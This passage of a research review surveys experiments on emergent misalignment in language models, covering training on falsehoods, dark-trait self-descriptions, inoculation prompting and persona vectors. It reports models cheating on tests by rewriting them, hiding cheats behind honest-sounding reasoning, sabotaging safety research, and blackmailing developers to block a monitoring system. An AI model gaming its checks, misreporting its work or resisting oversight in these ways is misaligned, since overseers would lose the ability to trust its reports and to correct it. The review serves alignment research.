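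### Plausible falsehoods that changed little

Another team measured honesty more directly and found almost no spread. They gave 400 blog posts to Qwen 2.5 32B, each by a writer whose gender was on record, and asked it to reason to the most compelling verdict on that gender. The model had to commit to an answer, and it was wrong 29% of the time.

The researchers trained some copies of the model on its correct reasoning and others on its incorrect reasoning. In a second comparison, they used the 284 correct transcripts but, for one copy, made only the final verdict wrong. They then tested all the copies on unrelated tasks, including 90 questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. A judge scored how far the answers repeated the government's framing or avoided the question.

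All four groups repeated the government's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original model, and the true-verdict and false-verdict groups scored the same. The result held for Gemma 3 27B, and was similar with reinforcement learning and with training on matched pairs of answers.

Training on a false verdict might have no effect if nothing in the model marks it as false, so the researchers also looked for false verdicts that the model represented as false. They sampled 16 answers for each post and kept 34 that were persuasive but wrong. A probe recovered the author's true gender from the model's activations in about 25 of the 34 cases (74%). Of the four groups in this comparison, the one trained on these answers gave the most dishonest answers about censored subjects. It was also the only group in any version of the experiment to repeat the government's framing more than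 the original model did. But it did no worse on a test of lying under pressure, and the researchers did not run all their other tests on it.

### Why the results may differ

The falsehoods were much less obvious in the blog experiment. Qwen's honest verdicts were wrong 29% of the time, so someone who always gave the wrong verdict would be only about 3.4 times (1 / 0.29) as likely to produce a given error as an honest guesser with the same error rate. If an honest person misplaced the Eiffel Tower once in a thousand answers, the ratio would be 1,000.

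Small ratios can add up over many examples, but the way the researchers chose the errors weakens even the figure of 3.4. The wrong transcripts came from posts that had already misled an honest attempt and would probably mislead others, so errors on them are weak evidence about character. The transcripts with a changed verdict have a different weakness. Their reasoning points to one answer but they end with another, which looks more like a slip than a lie.

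The arithmetic experiment also used more training data, with over a thousand questions for each level of wrongness, compared with 34 knowing falsehoods about bloggers. Training on those falsehoods gave the only sign of increased dishonesty, so a larger set might have had a clearer effect.

The two teams also measured different things, and neither ran the other's main tests. A model that repeats official framing or gives in to pressure may never express a wish to harm anyone, and a hostile model may be frank about its hostility, so both results could be right. The age of the models is a less likely explanation for the disagreement, since Villegas-Suarez and colleagues reproduced their experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, which is from the same generation as the model in the blog experiment.

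The hardest difference to assess is whether the model represents its statement as a lie. A probe can find information in a network that plays no part in producing the answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does rather than what it believes, and may teach a reflex rather than the deceptive strategy researchers hoped for. A model could learn to end a certain kind of prompt with "male" without representing that answer as misleading. In the blog experiment, even a prompt that described the model as a deceiver who knew the truth had no consistent effect.

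A reflex limited to a topic would not explain why models trained on false arithmetic gave hostile answers to unrelated questions. The simplest way to reconcile the results is that false statements change a model's character when they are strong evidence about the speaker, and not all false statements are. To test this, researchers could train models on statements that the models firmly represent as false, half of them believable to a listener and half absurd, and measure misalignment and lying. If only the absurd statements caused misalignment, the effect would have little to do with deception.

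### Whether self-description follows conduct

A person whose self-image has changed would probably describe themselves differently. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* tested whether harmful models do so by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six sets of bad examples. Each fine-tuned model answered 350 questions on sensitive topics. It also read descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and chose the one it resembled more.

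Models trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice chose the misaligned description of themselves 96% to 100% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned description. Yet when the researchers took the worst of ten answers to each question, 97% of the security model's answers and 92% of the legal model's were harmful, compared with 87% to 93% for the models that chose the misaligned description.

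The same division appeared when the models had to pick out their own answers. Each model saw one of its answers next to an alternative of the opposite kind, harmful or harmless, and chose the one it was more likely to give. The financial model picked 99% of its most harmful answers, while the insecure-code model picked 14% of its most harmful answers and 97% of its harmless ones. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar but weaker pattern.

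Some of the models that called themselves aligned may have been describing themselves accurately. The study judged each question by the worst of ten answers, so a question counted as harmful even if the other nine answers were fine. A model that usually answers a question well is right to say it is more likely to give the harmless answer, even when shown a harmful one it wrote. The study would be stronger evidence of mistaken self-description if it had compared each model's claim with how often that model gave harmful answers to the same question.

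Other evidence from the study suggests that a model's behaviour and its self-assessment are partly separate. In a preliminary analysis of the activations, the directions that tracked harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly at right angles, so a model could move along one with little change along the other. Training a model to claim consciousness before giving it the bad advice made it rate itself as more misaligned but hardly changed its behaviour.

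People can also behave badly while thinking well of themselves, but Mazar and colleagues theorize that self-image still limits how much people cheat. Nothing in the security model's behaviour suggests such a limit.

### Changing the self-description first

The Dark Triad consists of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, which psychologists measure with questionnaires. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained seven models to respond to the questionnaire statements as a person with extreme traits would, by strongly agreeing or disagreeing. The smallest training set had just 36 statements.

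They then gave the models tasks in which a lie would benefit the liar and harm someone else. The original models lied on 34% of these trials, models trained on all three traits on 48%, and models trained only on narcissism on 54%. In moral dilemmas where causing harm is wrong by both the usual rules and the consequences, models trained on all three traits endorsed the harmful act 44% of the time, up from 22%. Copies trained to give the opposite questionnaire answers scored lower than the original models on a separate measure of the dark traits, so the content of the answers mattered, not just the training on questionnaires.

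The training sets were about as small as the set of 34 knowing falsehoods about bloggers, which had only a weak effect. The two experiments used different models and tests, but a small number of examples is evidently not always an obstacle. An answer about one's own character may be more direct evidence about the speaker than a wrong guess about a stranger.

The study also tested 318 people, and its data show that the models resemble them only loosely, though Lulla and colleagues argue that the resemblance is close. In people, lying was associated with narcissism, but the statistical model that included this link predicted new participants' narcissism scores worse than guessing the average would. People's readiness to cause harm for a greater good was associated specifically with Machiavellianism, whereas training models for any of the three traits raised this readiness by a similar amount.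 All the dark models scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait they were trained on. The training seems to have produced a generally darker character rather than three distinct human ones.

These results show that training a model to describe itself as manipulative can make it lie more, which is the direction of influence that self-image theory requires. They do not show that the self-description caused the lies, since the training could have changed one underlying representation that affects both. The tests also required answers as numbers or yes-or-no choices, and the models had become worse at following other kinds of instructions, so it is unknown whether they would deceive a user in ordinary conversation.

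### Whether choice matters

In people, changes in self-image may depend on choice. Psychologists study this by asking people to argue for a position they oppose, then measuring what they believe. According to cognitive dissonance theory, the mismatch between belief and conduct is uncomfortable, and people change the belief to reduce the discomfort. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance* notes that early researchers thought this change required choice.

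In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried the procedure on GPT-4o. They had it write essays for or against Vladimir Putin, told it to disregard them, and asked for its true opinion of him. In some of the main experiment's 900 conversations, they ordered it to write a particular essay. In others, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful.

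GPT-4o's ratings moved towards the view in the essay it had just written, and moved further when it had supposedly chosen which essay to write. The gap between its ratings after positive and negative essays was 2.32 standard deviations with a choice and 1.76 without one. Differences in essay quality, as rated by Claude 3.5, did not explain the effect of choice. But about three-quarters of the shift appeared without a choice, where the classic theory expects little change.

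Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, found that GPT-4o's ratings shifted even when the user supplied the essay. The basic effect therefore requires only that the essay be in the conversation, and is not evidence about a model's view of its own conduct. They did not repeat the comparison between choice and no choice, so the extra shift of about half a standard deviation with choice still needs an explanation. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), the original team said that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and offered new data against the criticism.

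The effect of choice has a simple explanation that does not involve discomfort. An essay that someone volunteers to write is better evidence of their opinions than one they were ordered to write, so a model predicting what the same speaker will say next should give it more weight. According to self-perception theory, people similarly work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do. Researchers could test this explanation of the model's behavior by describing the essay and the choice as another person's and asking the model to predict that person's opinion of Putin. A shift of the same size would mean that the model was drawing an ordinary inference about a speaker.

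The human evidence is also weaker than it once seemed. In a replication across 39 laboratories, published in 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues found no significant difference in attitudes between people who had a choice about writing the essay and people who had little choice. GPT-4o's training text probably included many descriptions of the original experiments, and its behaviour on this point is closer to those descriptions than to the behaviour of people in the replication.

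*Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) tested lying more directly, using a version of an experiment in which people accepted $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task was enjoyable. In the original experiment, people who lied for $1 later rated the task more highly than those paid $20, supposedly because $1 was too little to justify the lie. The language-model agents' ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. The agents mentioned dissonance in their written reasoning but did nothing to reduce it until the researchers changed the prompt to offer ways of doing so.

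All of these effects occurred within a single conversation and left the weights unchanged. No one appears to have trained some models on lies they supposedly chose to tell and others on lies they were ordered to tell, and then compared the models' honesty in a new conversation.

### The motive to look good to oneself

The human theory also includes a motive to think well of oneself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found a pattern that at first looks similar when they asked models to attach names such as GPT or Gemini to positive and negative words. GPT-4o showed no significant preference for its own name when the prompt didn't identify the model. When told it was ChatGPT, it matched the words in GPT's favour over Gemini's 94% of the time, and when told it was Gemini, it did so less than 1% of the time.

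The favourable associations therefore follow whatever identity the model is given. Telling a model that it was not ChatGPT did not have the same effect, so the name's presence in the prompt does not by itself explain them. In most of the tests, the associations persisted even when the model was instructed to be unbiased. The wider study found self-preference in eight models, and also in judgements about job candidates.

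But a positive association with one's own name is not a motive to protect a good opinion of oneself. Such a motive should respond to a threat to that opinion. A model that had just lied and was reminded of it might lie less on the next task, or do something generous to compensate, as people did in the experiments by Gneezy and colleagues. The self-preference study did not measure either behavior. A one-line prompt also easily reverses the model's preference, whereas reading a false name badge would not transfer a person's self-esteem to a rival. This suggests that the model has no lasting self-regard to protect.

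### Rationalisation

A person who does not want to revise their self-image can instead reinterpret what they did. In Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of a smoker who responds to evidence against smoking by thinking of a grandmother who chain-smokes at 90.

Models produce similar text. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model in various preferences, such as taking a payment now over a larger one later, and then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the principles less often and increasingly twisted them in its written reasoning to support what it had been trained to do. The same happened when the researchers reversed the preference and the principles, so the effect did not depend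 on the conduct being harmful.

It is unclear whether this text functions as rationalisation. In people, an excuse is thought to preserve a good self-image and so make it easier to repeat the offence. The model in this experiment had a strong trained preference and was instructed to reason through principles that opposed it, so it would be expected to write text connecting the two even if it had no self-image to protect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which described the pattern earlier, also cautioned that written reasoning may not reveal how a model reached its answer. Researchers could test this by preventing the model from writing justifications and measuring whether the trained behaviour became less common. If it did not, the justifications would be a by-product.

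### How much of the mechanism carries over

Self-image has a partial counterpart in language models. Training on false statements or dark self-descriptions can change the apparent character of the speaker, which then affects unrelated answers. The evidence for this spread in models is better than the human evidence, which consists mainly of a hypothetical question about taking paper from work. The model evidence is much weaker for lying in particular than for misalignment in general.

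The experiments provide no good evidence that models want to see themselves as honest, and they show only the outward form of rationalisation. In people, that wish might keep lies small or lead to amends, but there is no reason yet to expect either from a model. Whether a model becomes more dishonest should depend on how strongly its training examples suggest a dishonest speaker, and lies told within the rules of a game may suggest one only weakly.

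## Experiments that tell the model the conduct is permitted

If lies told within the rules of a game are weak evidence of a dishonest speaker, a model trained on them should stay more honest elsewhere than a model trained on the same lies without the game. Researchers have tested this idea by keeping the training answers the same and changing only the reason for giving them. Their experiments mostly use insecure code, cheating on tests and wrong trivia answers rather than lies told in games.

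### Insecure code for a security course

The study that discovered emergent misalignment included a comparison of this kind. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code. Nobody had asked for security holes, and the assistant did not mention them. In conversations unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026.

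*Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that two control groups did not show this effect. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure answers, but with the user asking for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as preparing examples for a class. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request protects the model because it explains the code without assuming malice. A malicious assistant and a helpful one would both write insecure code for a teacher who asked for it, so the code's likelihood ratio between them is close to 1.

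However, the request also removes the deception, because a teacher who asks for insecure code knows what they are getting. In Werewolf, the rules permit lying, but the werewolves still have to fool the villagers. The control therefore shows that a model can train on harmful-looking answers without becoming broadly misaligned, but it doesn't show what happens when a model is allowed to deceive someone.

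The protection also varies between models. Nadaf cites a 2025 study of open models by Dickson. Training on requested insecure code raised misalignment significantly above the original level in that study, though less than training on unrequested code.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting turns this kind of framing into a training technique. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, applied it in four steps:

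1. Collect the training examples, such as programming requests answered with insecure code.
2. Add an instruction before each example that calls for the unwanted trait. Theirs was "You are a malicious, evil assistant."
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples, without changing the answers.
4. Remove the instruction and test the model in ordinary conversations.

The effect can be selective. In a harmless example, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model later answered in English but still often used capitals, which the instruction hadn't mentioned.

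The instruction about being evil greatly reduced broad misalignment after training on insecure code, and did the same for two other sets of examples. The models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent, so they learned the narrow conduct with much less of the change of character that usually comes with it. Role framing predicts a similar result in people, where someone can become good at lying in a game and stay honest outside it.

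Telling the model that its code often contained a subtle error but that it was otherwise honest and helpful also prevented the misalignment. A nearly identical instruction that didn't mention the errors did not prevent it.

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction works by making the answers less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose a model writes insecure code 5% of the time and training raises this to 99%, an increase of 7.5 in the log-odds used earlier. If an instruction has already brought the rate to 95%, the increase is only 1.7. A smaller change leaves less to carry over into conversations without the instruction.

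On this explanation, permission isn't necessary. Telling a model that it is evil doesn't permit anything, but it makes bad conduct more likely. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first trained a small model to speak Spanish whenever its instructions called it Bob. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although it doesn't give permission to speak it. A similar attempt with capital letters and the name Alice had a weaker effect.

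Nevan Wichers and colleagues developed the same technique independently in 2025. In the online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of that project wrote that the original theory was about obedience, since a model that learns bad behaviour its instructions ask for is still doing as it was told. The commenter had come to think that the instruction works by making the model behave worse than the training examples, so training does not strengthen a cheating persona.

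### Cheating in production training

All of these models learned from answers that someone had already collected. Reinforcement learning is closer to playing a game. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied it in programming environments that the company uses to train its commercial models. As Golechha and colleagues recount, models that learned to cheat on these tasks also behaved badly in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users.

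MacDiarmid and colleagues then added permission to cheat to the training instructions. In one version, they asked the model to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the developers understand their environments, and described cheating as "helpful, aligned behavior". In a milder version, they told the model only that the goal was to pass the grading script. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of permission reduced the misalignment by 75 to 90%.

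Correcting the model afterwards removed less of the misalignment. When MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the cheating models ordinary safety training based on human preferences, misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some measures when the model acted as an agent.

The researchers also tried adding the permission afterwards. They inserted text saying that cheating was acceptable into records of completed attempts, then fine-tuned a model on the edited records. The model still became misaligned, especially in agent tasks. The permission seems to have worked better when it was present while the model was deciding what to do. But this variant also replaced reinforcement learning with fine-tuning, so the timing may not be the only cause of the difference.

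### Attempts to reproduce the result

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models in March 2026. They trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. Most learned to cheat, but broad misalignment was low and inconsistent. Four of the most misaligned models from the runs that described the loopholes in the prompt had overall misalignment rates between 4.0% and 6.4%. Much of this misalignment came from a single test, in which the model can frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

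Permission did not measurably help in the work by Golechha and colleagues. In the online discussion of that work, one reader noted that the prompt asking the model to cheat had the highest average misalignment. Someone who replied agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much. If cheating barely changes a model's character, permission has little to prevent, so this result is only weak evidence against the technique.

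The low rates are not unusual. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also found cheating without severe misalignment. Nadaf cites a 2026 replication in which narrow fine-tuning made only 2 of 12 open models consistently misaligned.

One result from Golechha and colleagues does not fit the idea that training teaches a model about its own character. When they penalised a 32-billion-parameter model for drifting from its original version, it cheated while writing reasoning that described an honest attempt at the problem. Without the penalty, it discussed the cheat openly. The model that concealed its cheating was more deceptive, but it showed less misalignment elsewhere. The penalty may explain this, because it keeps all of the model's behaviour closer to that of the original model.

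A second replication succeeded. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered to expect wrong answers. The model could pass by ending the program before any test ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The instructions described both methods.

The researchers measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from long conversations in which another model probed for bad behaviour, and one from the test about framing a colleague. The last came from a scenario in which the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a system that monitors it. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned, but those that learned to cheat with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

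### Teaching the model to approve of cheating

Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same justification as a belief. A developer may not control all of a model's later training, so a belief that protected the model in advance would be more useful than an instruction that someone has to add each time. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 56,000 fictional articles, reports and essays describing a world in which experts had come to see reward hacking as part of good AI development. They trained the model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones, and then ran the same reinforcement learning without a prompt that permitted reward hacking.

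The documents changed the model's answers about cheating. It approved of reward hacking when asked directly, when told to doubt what it had recently learned, and at the end of a debate in which another model argued against it. It also judged examples of cheating from its own training more favourably than the original model did. On average, it approved more strongly than the original model did under the milder permitting prompt.

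This approval did not reduce misalignment. After learning to cheat, the four models trained on the documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five that had learned to cheat with neither documents nor permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The document-trained models had the higher average on all ten measures.

Part of this gap existed before the reinforcement learning began. The documents alone raised the blackmail score from near 0 to about 0.9, and Jose and Stastny could not fully explain why. The comparison is fairer without the blackmail test. Learning to cheat then raised the document-trained model's score by 0.134, from 0.298 to 0.432, but raised the original model's score by only 0.033, from 0.265 to 0.298. The documents therefore seem to have made the effect of cheating worse.

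Extra practice at cheating probably doesn't explain the difference between the groups. The document-trained models learned to cheat sooner, but both groups ended up cheating almost every time. By then the advantages were close to zero, so further training changed little.

Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. The model had probably learned in pretraining that cheating goes with other bad behaviour, and more text about cheating may have strengthened the link. To test whether documents can influence later training, they wrote another 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences. A model trained on these reasoned more in terms of consequences after it learned to cheat. Without the documents, learning to cheat made no meaningful difference to how much the model reasoned this way.

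The content of the documents may also matter. In a sample essay that Jose and Stastny published, the admirable AI systems find loopholes and tell their developers about them. The model in the experiment used loopholes to earn reward and was not trained to report them. By that essay's standards this was wrong, so the documents may not have permitted it. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific cheats might have worked better.

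Researchers can also remove a prompt before testing a model, but they can't remove a belief stored in its weights. The prompt may have protected the model partly because the cheating became tied to the prompt, which was absent from the tests. In that case, the experiment would not show that justification works better during the act than as a standing belief. Beliefs can make a difference in other settings, since false answers did less damage in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' study when they came from a coherent story.

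The result is a reason not to judge a model's character by what it says about its conduct. But it is limited to one model and one set of tasks, and the experiment used far fewer documents than a company might.

### When the permission is gone

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how completely a model's conduct can depend on a prompt. The researchers had models combine a set of numbers to reach a target, as in the television game Countdown. Each model received one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it could change either. The researchers could therefore count exactly how often it passed the test without solving the puzzle.

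They first fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then learned to cheat 96% of the time. On a separate set of programming tasks, 38% of its solutions that passed the visible tests involved cheating, compared with 3% for the original model.

In another version, the training prompt pointed out that the model could rewrite the test so that it always passed. Two models cheated almost every time with this text in the prompt and almost never after the researchers removed it. The text described a loophole without saying that using it was acceptable, which is further evidence that permission may not be what produces the effect.

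Cheating nearly vanished in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, whereas Tan and colleagues' models kept writing insecure code. This may be because each instruction kept only what it described from spreading. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" describes a bad character, while the text about the loophole describes one specific cheat. If so, a prompt that only describes lying in a game might stop the lying outside the game without preventing other changes in character. Khalifa and colleagues did not test for broad misalignment, so their results cannot settle this.

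Removing bad conduct also does not guarantee good conduct. A model could stop lying, for example, without becoming informative. In *Countdown-Code*, the prompt reduced the number of puzzles the model really solved early in training, and that number only partly recovered. Penalising cheating, or removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning, preserved more of the model's ability. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found a similar problem with models that agree with users' false claims about arithmetic. After inoculation, these models rarely gave the correct answer instead.

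### When a new situation resembles the training

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether the misalignment was gone or just harder to find. They repeated Betley and colleagues' classroom experiment with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment in ordinary conversations. They then asked the same questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, including a remark that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost none in either case. The effect was much smaller in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

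Their experiment on deliberate falsehoods comes closest to permitted lying. The researchers trained models on 6,000 trivia questions with confident, clearly wrong answers, under an instruction to get trivia wrong but handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. Without that instruction, the trained models behaved well on the usual open-ended questions. With it restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of these questions after training on another model's wrong answers, and to 11.6% after training on its own.

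The permission covered only trivia, so it did not extend to those questions. The instruction kept the bad behaviour out of ordinary conversations, but when it was present, the model went beyond what it allowed. This is like a person playing Werewolf who lies about being a werewolf and also steals from the other players.

Misalignment was less common when the training examples included written reasoning. In a version for DeepSeek-V3.1, the instruction described the wrong answers as a kind of game. With that instruction, misalignment was 18.4% after training on answers without reasoning and 3.1% after training on answers with reasoning, which could explain that the user wanted a wrong answer. The reasoning text doesn't account for the whole drop, because the rate fell to 6.3% even when the researchers deleted the reasoning and left its empty markers in place. Reasoning models that write out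 their thoughts during game training may still benefit in the same way.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested an instruction to play a role. They trained GPT-4.1 on examples that included 90 answers consistent with Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When training included no special instruction, the model later gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question was formatted like those examples. When training included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the resulting models almost never did so without a system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation). They did so nearly every time when the training instruction was restored.

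Other instructions could also bring the character back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some copies of the model and made others claim to be Hitler 90% of the time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" sometimes brought him back. A person would understand this as a request to stay out of the role, but the model seems to have responded partly to the words it shared with the training instruction. After training with a different role instruction, about well-known people of the twentieth century, only very similar wording brought the character back.

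*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that a strong inoculation prompt reduced misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three models, and that the protection partly persisted even when the prompt was present during testing.

### Understanding a role or recognising a pattern

These results could mean either that a model takes account of the reason for the conduct, or that it simply learns to behave differently when certain words are present. Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues shows that a model can learn to confine bad conduct to one context without being told that the conduct is permitted. They trained models on recipes that contained poison only when the dish included fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.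 Nothing in the recipes made the poisoning acceptable, so the model had learned only where the bad conduct occurred.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found the same problem in inoculation prompting. They added irrelevant text to the training examples, such as a fact about Venus or a description of the assistant as a perfume designer. In their insecure-code experiment, one of these texts significantly reduced broad misalignment. When they used many different wordings of an inoculation prompt instead of one fixed wording, the protection against misalignment disappeared. They conclude that part of the published benefit comes from the difference between training and test prompts, but they could not determine how much. They used only one training run for each result, and their models were weaker than GPT-4.1.

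Meaning does matter in other experiments. Tan and colleagues' near-identical prompt without the errors gave no protection, and *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found more protection from relevant prompts than from placebo prompts. The messages in Betley and colleagues' classroom examples varied in wording and stated purpose, so the model could not have relied on one repeated phrase. But the messages still had much in common, and one that imitated them was enough to bring out misalignment in GPT-4.1.

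A related technique offers clearer evidence that models can learn what a frame means. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check users' sums, with a reward that often favoured agreeing with a wrong answer. Each prompt included a label describing how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The researchers then tested the model with a label that had not appeared in training, describing a strict evaluator. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled labels. The labels helped only when they matched the reward, and what the model learned carried over to the new label. But in three of the nine training runs, the model did not learn to use the labels.

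### Comparison with human roles

Werewolf players agree to the rules before playing, so permission to deceive comes from the people who may be deceived. In the model experiments, it usually comes from the developer, who writes a sentence into the training text. When a model cheats on a test, this is close to consent, because the test is the developer's own. But the instruction in the trivia experiment allowed a model to give false answers to users who might not know about it, much as an employer might authorise staff to mislead customers. No published experiment appears to compare permission from the person deceived with permission from someone else.

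People also usually know when a game is over. These experiments cannot measure whether a model has any similar feeling, but they can measure how it behaves at the game's boundary. A person who has understood the rules can apply them when the wording changes, and can tell that an instruction to stay out of character is not a request to play one. Some of the models could not do this reliably, so on this point they are more like someone whose behaviour depends on cues than like a player who has understood the rules.

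People may similarly carry deception from a bluffing game into a salary negotiation, since the two have something in common, but the human experiments do not settle whether they do. The risk is easier to demonstrate in models. After ordinary training on insecure code, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task. Evaluators should therefore ask a model trained on Werewolf about secret loyalties, accusations and votes in a setting where it is supposed to be honest. Tests that use only unrelated conversations could miss the conditions in which it is most likely to lie.

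### How much of role framing carries over

Of the four mechanisms, role framing has the best-supported counterpart in language models. Several teams kept the bad conduct the same, changed only its context, and found that less of the conduct, or of the character associated with it, appeared in ordinary conversations. This is the main prediction of role framing, and research on humans has hardly tested it. The counterpart is still partial, because the boundary between contexts may depend on the wording of the training text rather than the rules it describes.

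It is also unclear whether permission itself protects the model, or only the expectation of lying that it creates. A direct test would train copies of a model on the same believable lies, each with one of four instructions. Two instructions would make lying likely, one by permitting it and the other by describing the model as a liar. The other two would leave lying unlikely, one while permitting it and the other while forbidding it. If permission itself matters, the models that had it should be more honest afterwards than models that were equally likely to lie without it. If only expectation matters, calling the model a liar should protect it as well as permission does.

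## Measurements of personas inside the network

A model trained on wrong trivia answers might turn hostile because its representation of the speaker has changed, or because many small weight changes happen to affect its answers to unrelated questions. Its answers would look the same either way, so researchers try to tell these causes apart by reading the model's internal activations, altering them, and seeing how its behaviour changes.

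### How to find and test a persona vector

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Qwen2.5-14B uses 5,120 of them per layer. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, describe how Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions for character traits in 2025. Chen's team ran a model with instructions to be evil and again with instructions to be kind, then subtracted one average from the other:

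v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The result, v, is a persona vector. If a fine-tuned model's activations lie further along v than the original model's, fine-tuning has moved the model towards the trait. Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning caused broad shifts of this kind, but a shift could accompany bad behaviour without causing it.

To test for causation, researchers change the activations while the model is running. Steering adds a multiple of v to an activation h:

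h′ = h + αv

Projection removes whatever part of h lies along v (scaled to length 1):

h′ = h − (h · v)v

If an activation measures 3 along a direction v, steering it by −5 changes that to −2, while projecting out v changes it to 0. If adding v produces the trait in an untouched model and removing it suppresses the trait in a trained one, v probably helps cause the trait. Any large disturbance can change a model's output, so the test also needs a random direction for comparison.

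### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

OpenAI researchers searched for such directions without choosing a trait in advance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke activations down into 2.1 million features, only a few of which were active at once. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code, selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most on 44 test questions, and steered the original model with each. Ten of these features controlled misalignment most strongly.

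The most powerful feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in this feature's activation perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models across the training sets. The increase was already visible when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%.

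Several of the other features concerned sarcasm and satire, which is relevant to the concern that training on absurd wrong answers teaches a model to sound like a prankster. Models trained on obviously bad advice did give more satirical answers. But subtly bad advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously bad advice, so absurdity cannot fully explain the misalignment. The comparison is imperfect because the scoring excluded satirical answers as incoherent and bad advice is harmful as well as false.

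Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. OpenAI's o3-mini became broadly misaligned when a grader rewarded it for inaccurate answers, although a score contains much less information than a written example. Personas such as "AntiGPT" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the resulting models.

### Removing and adding a persona subspace

The OpenAI team found its features by examining models that were already misaligned. Nadaf instead looked for persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same response after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker had been described.

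Nadaf extracted four directions for each of medicine, finance, sport and code. The four sets overlapped far more than random directions would (0.513 versus 0.0008, on a scale from 0 to 1). About 82% of what they shared lay outside the directions for writing style. Such shared directions form a persona subspace, which Nadaf then removed or added in several ways.

| Change to the persona subspace | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
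|---|---|---|
| Removed from activations throughout harmful fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Removed only when the fine-tuned model was answering | 36% fewer | No reduction with a random subspace |
| Added to the original model in increasing amounts | 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, then 45.4% | No misalignment with a random vector |
| Removed from the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |

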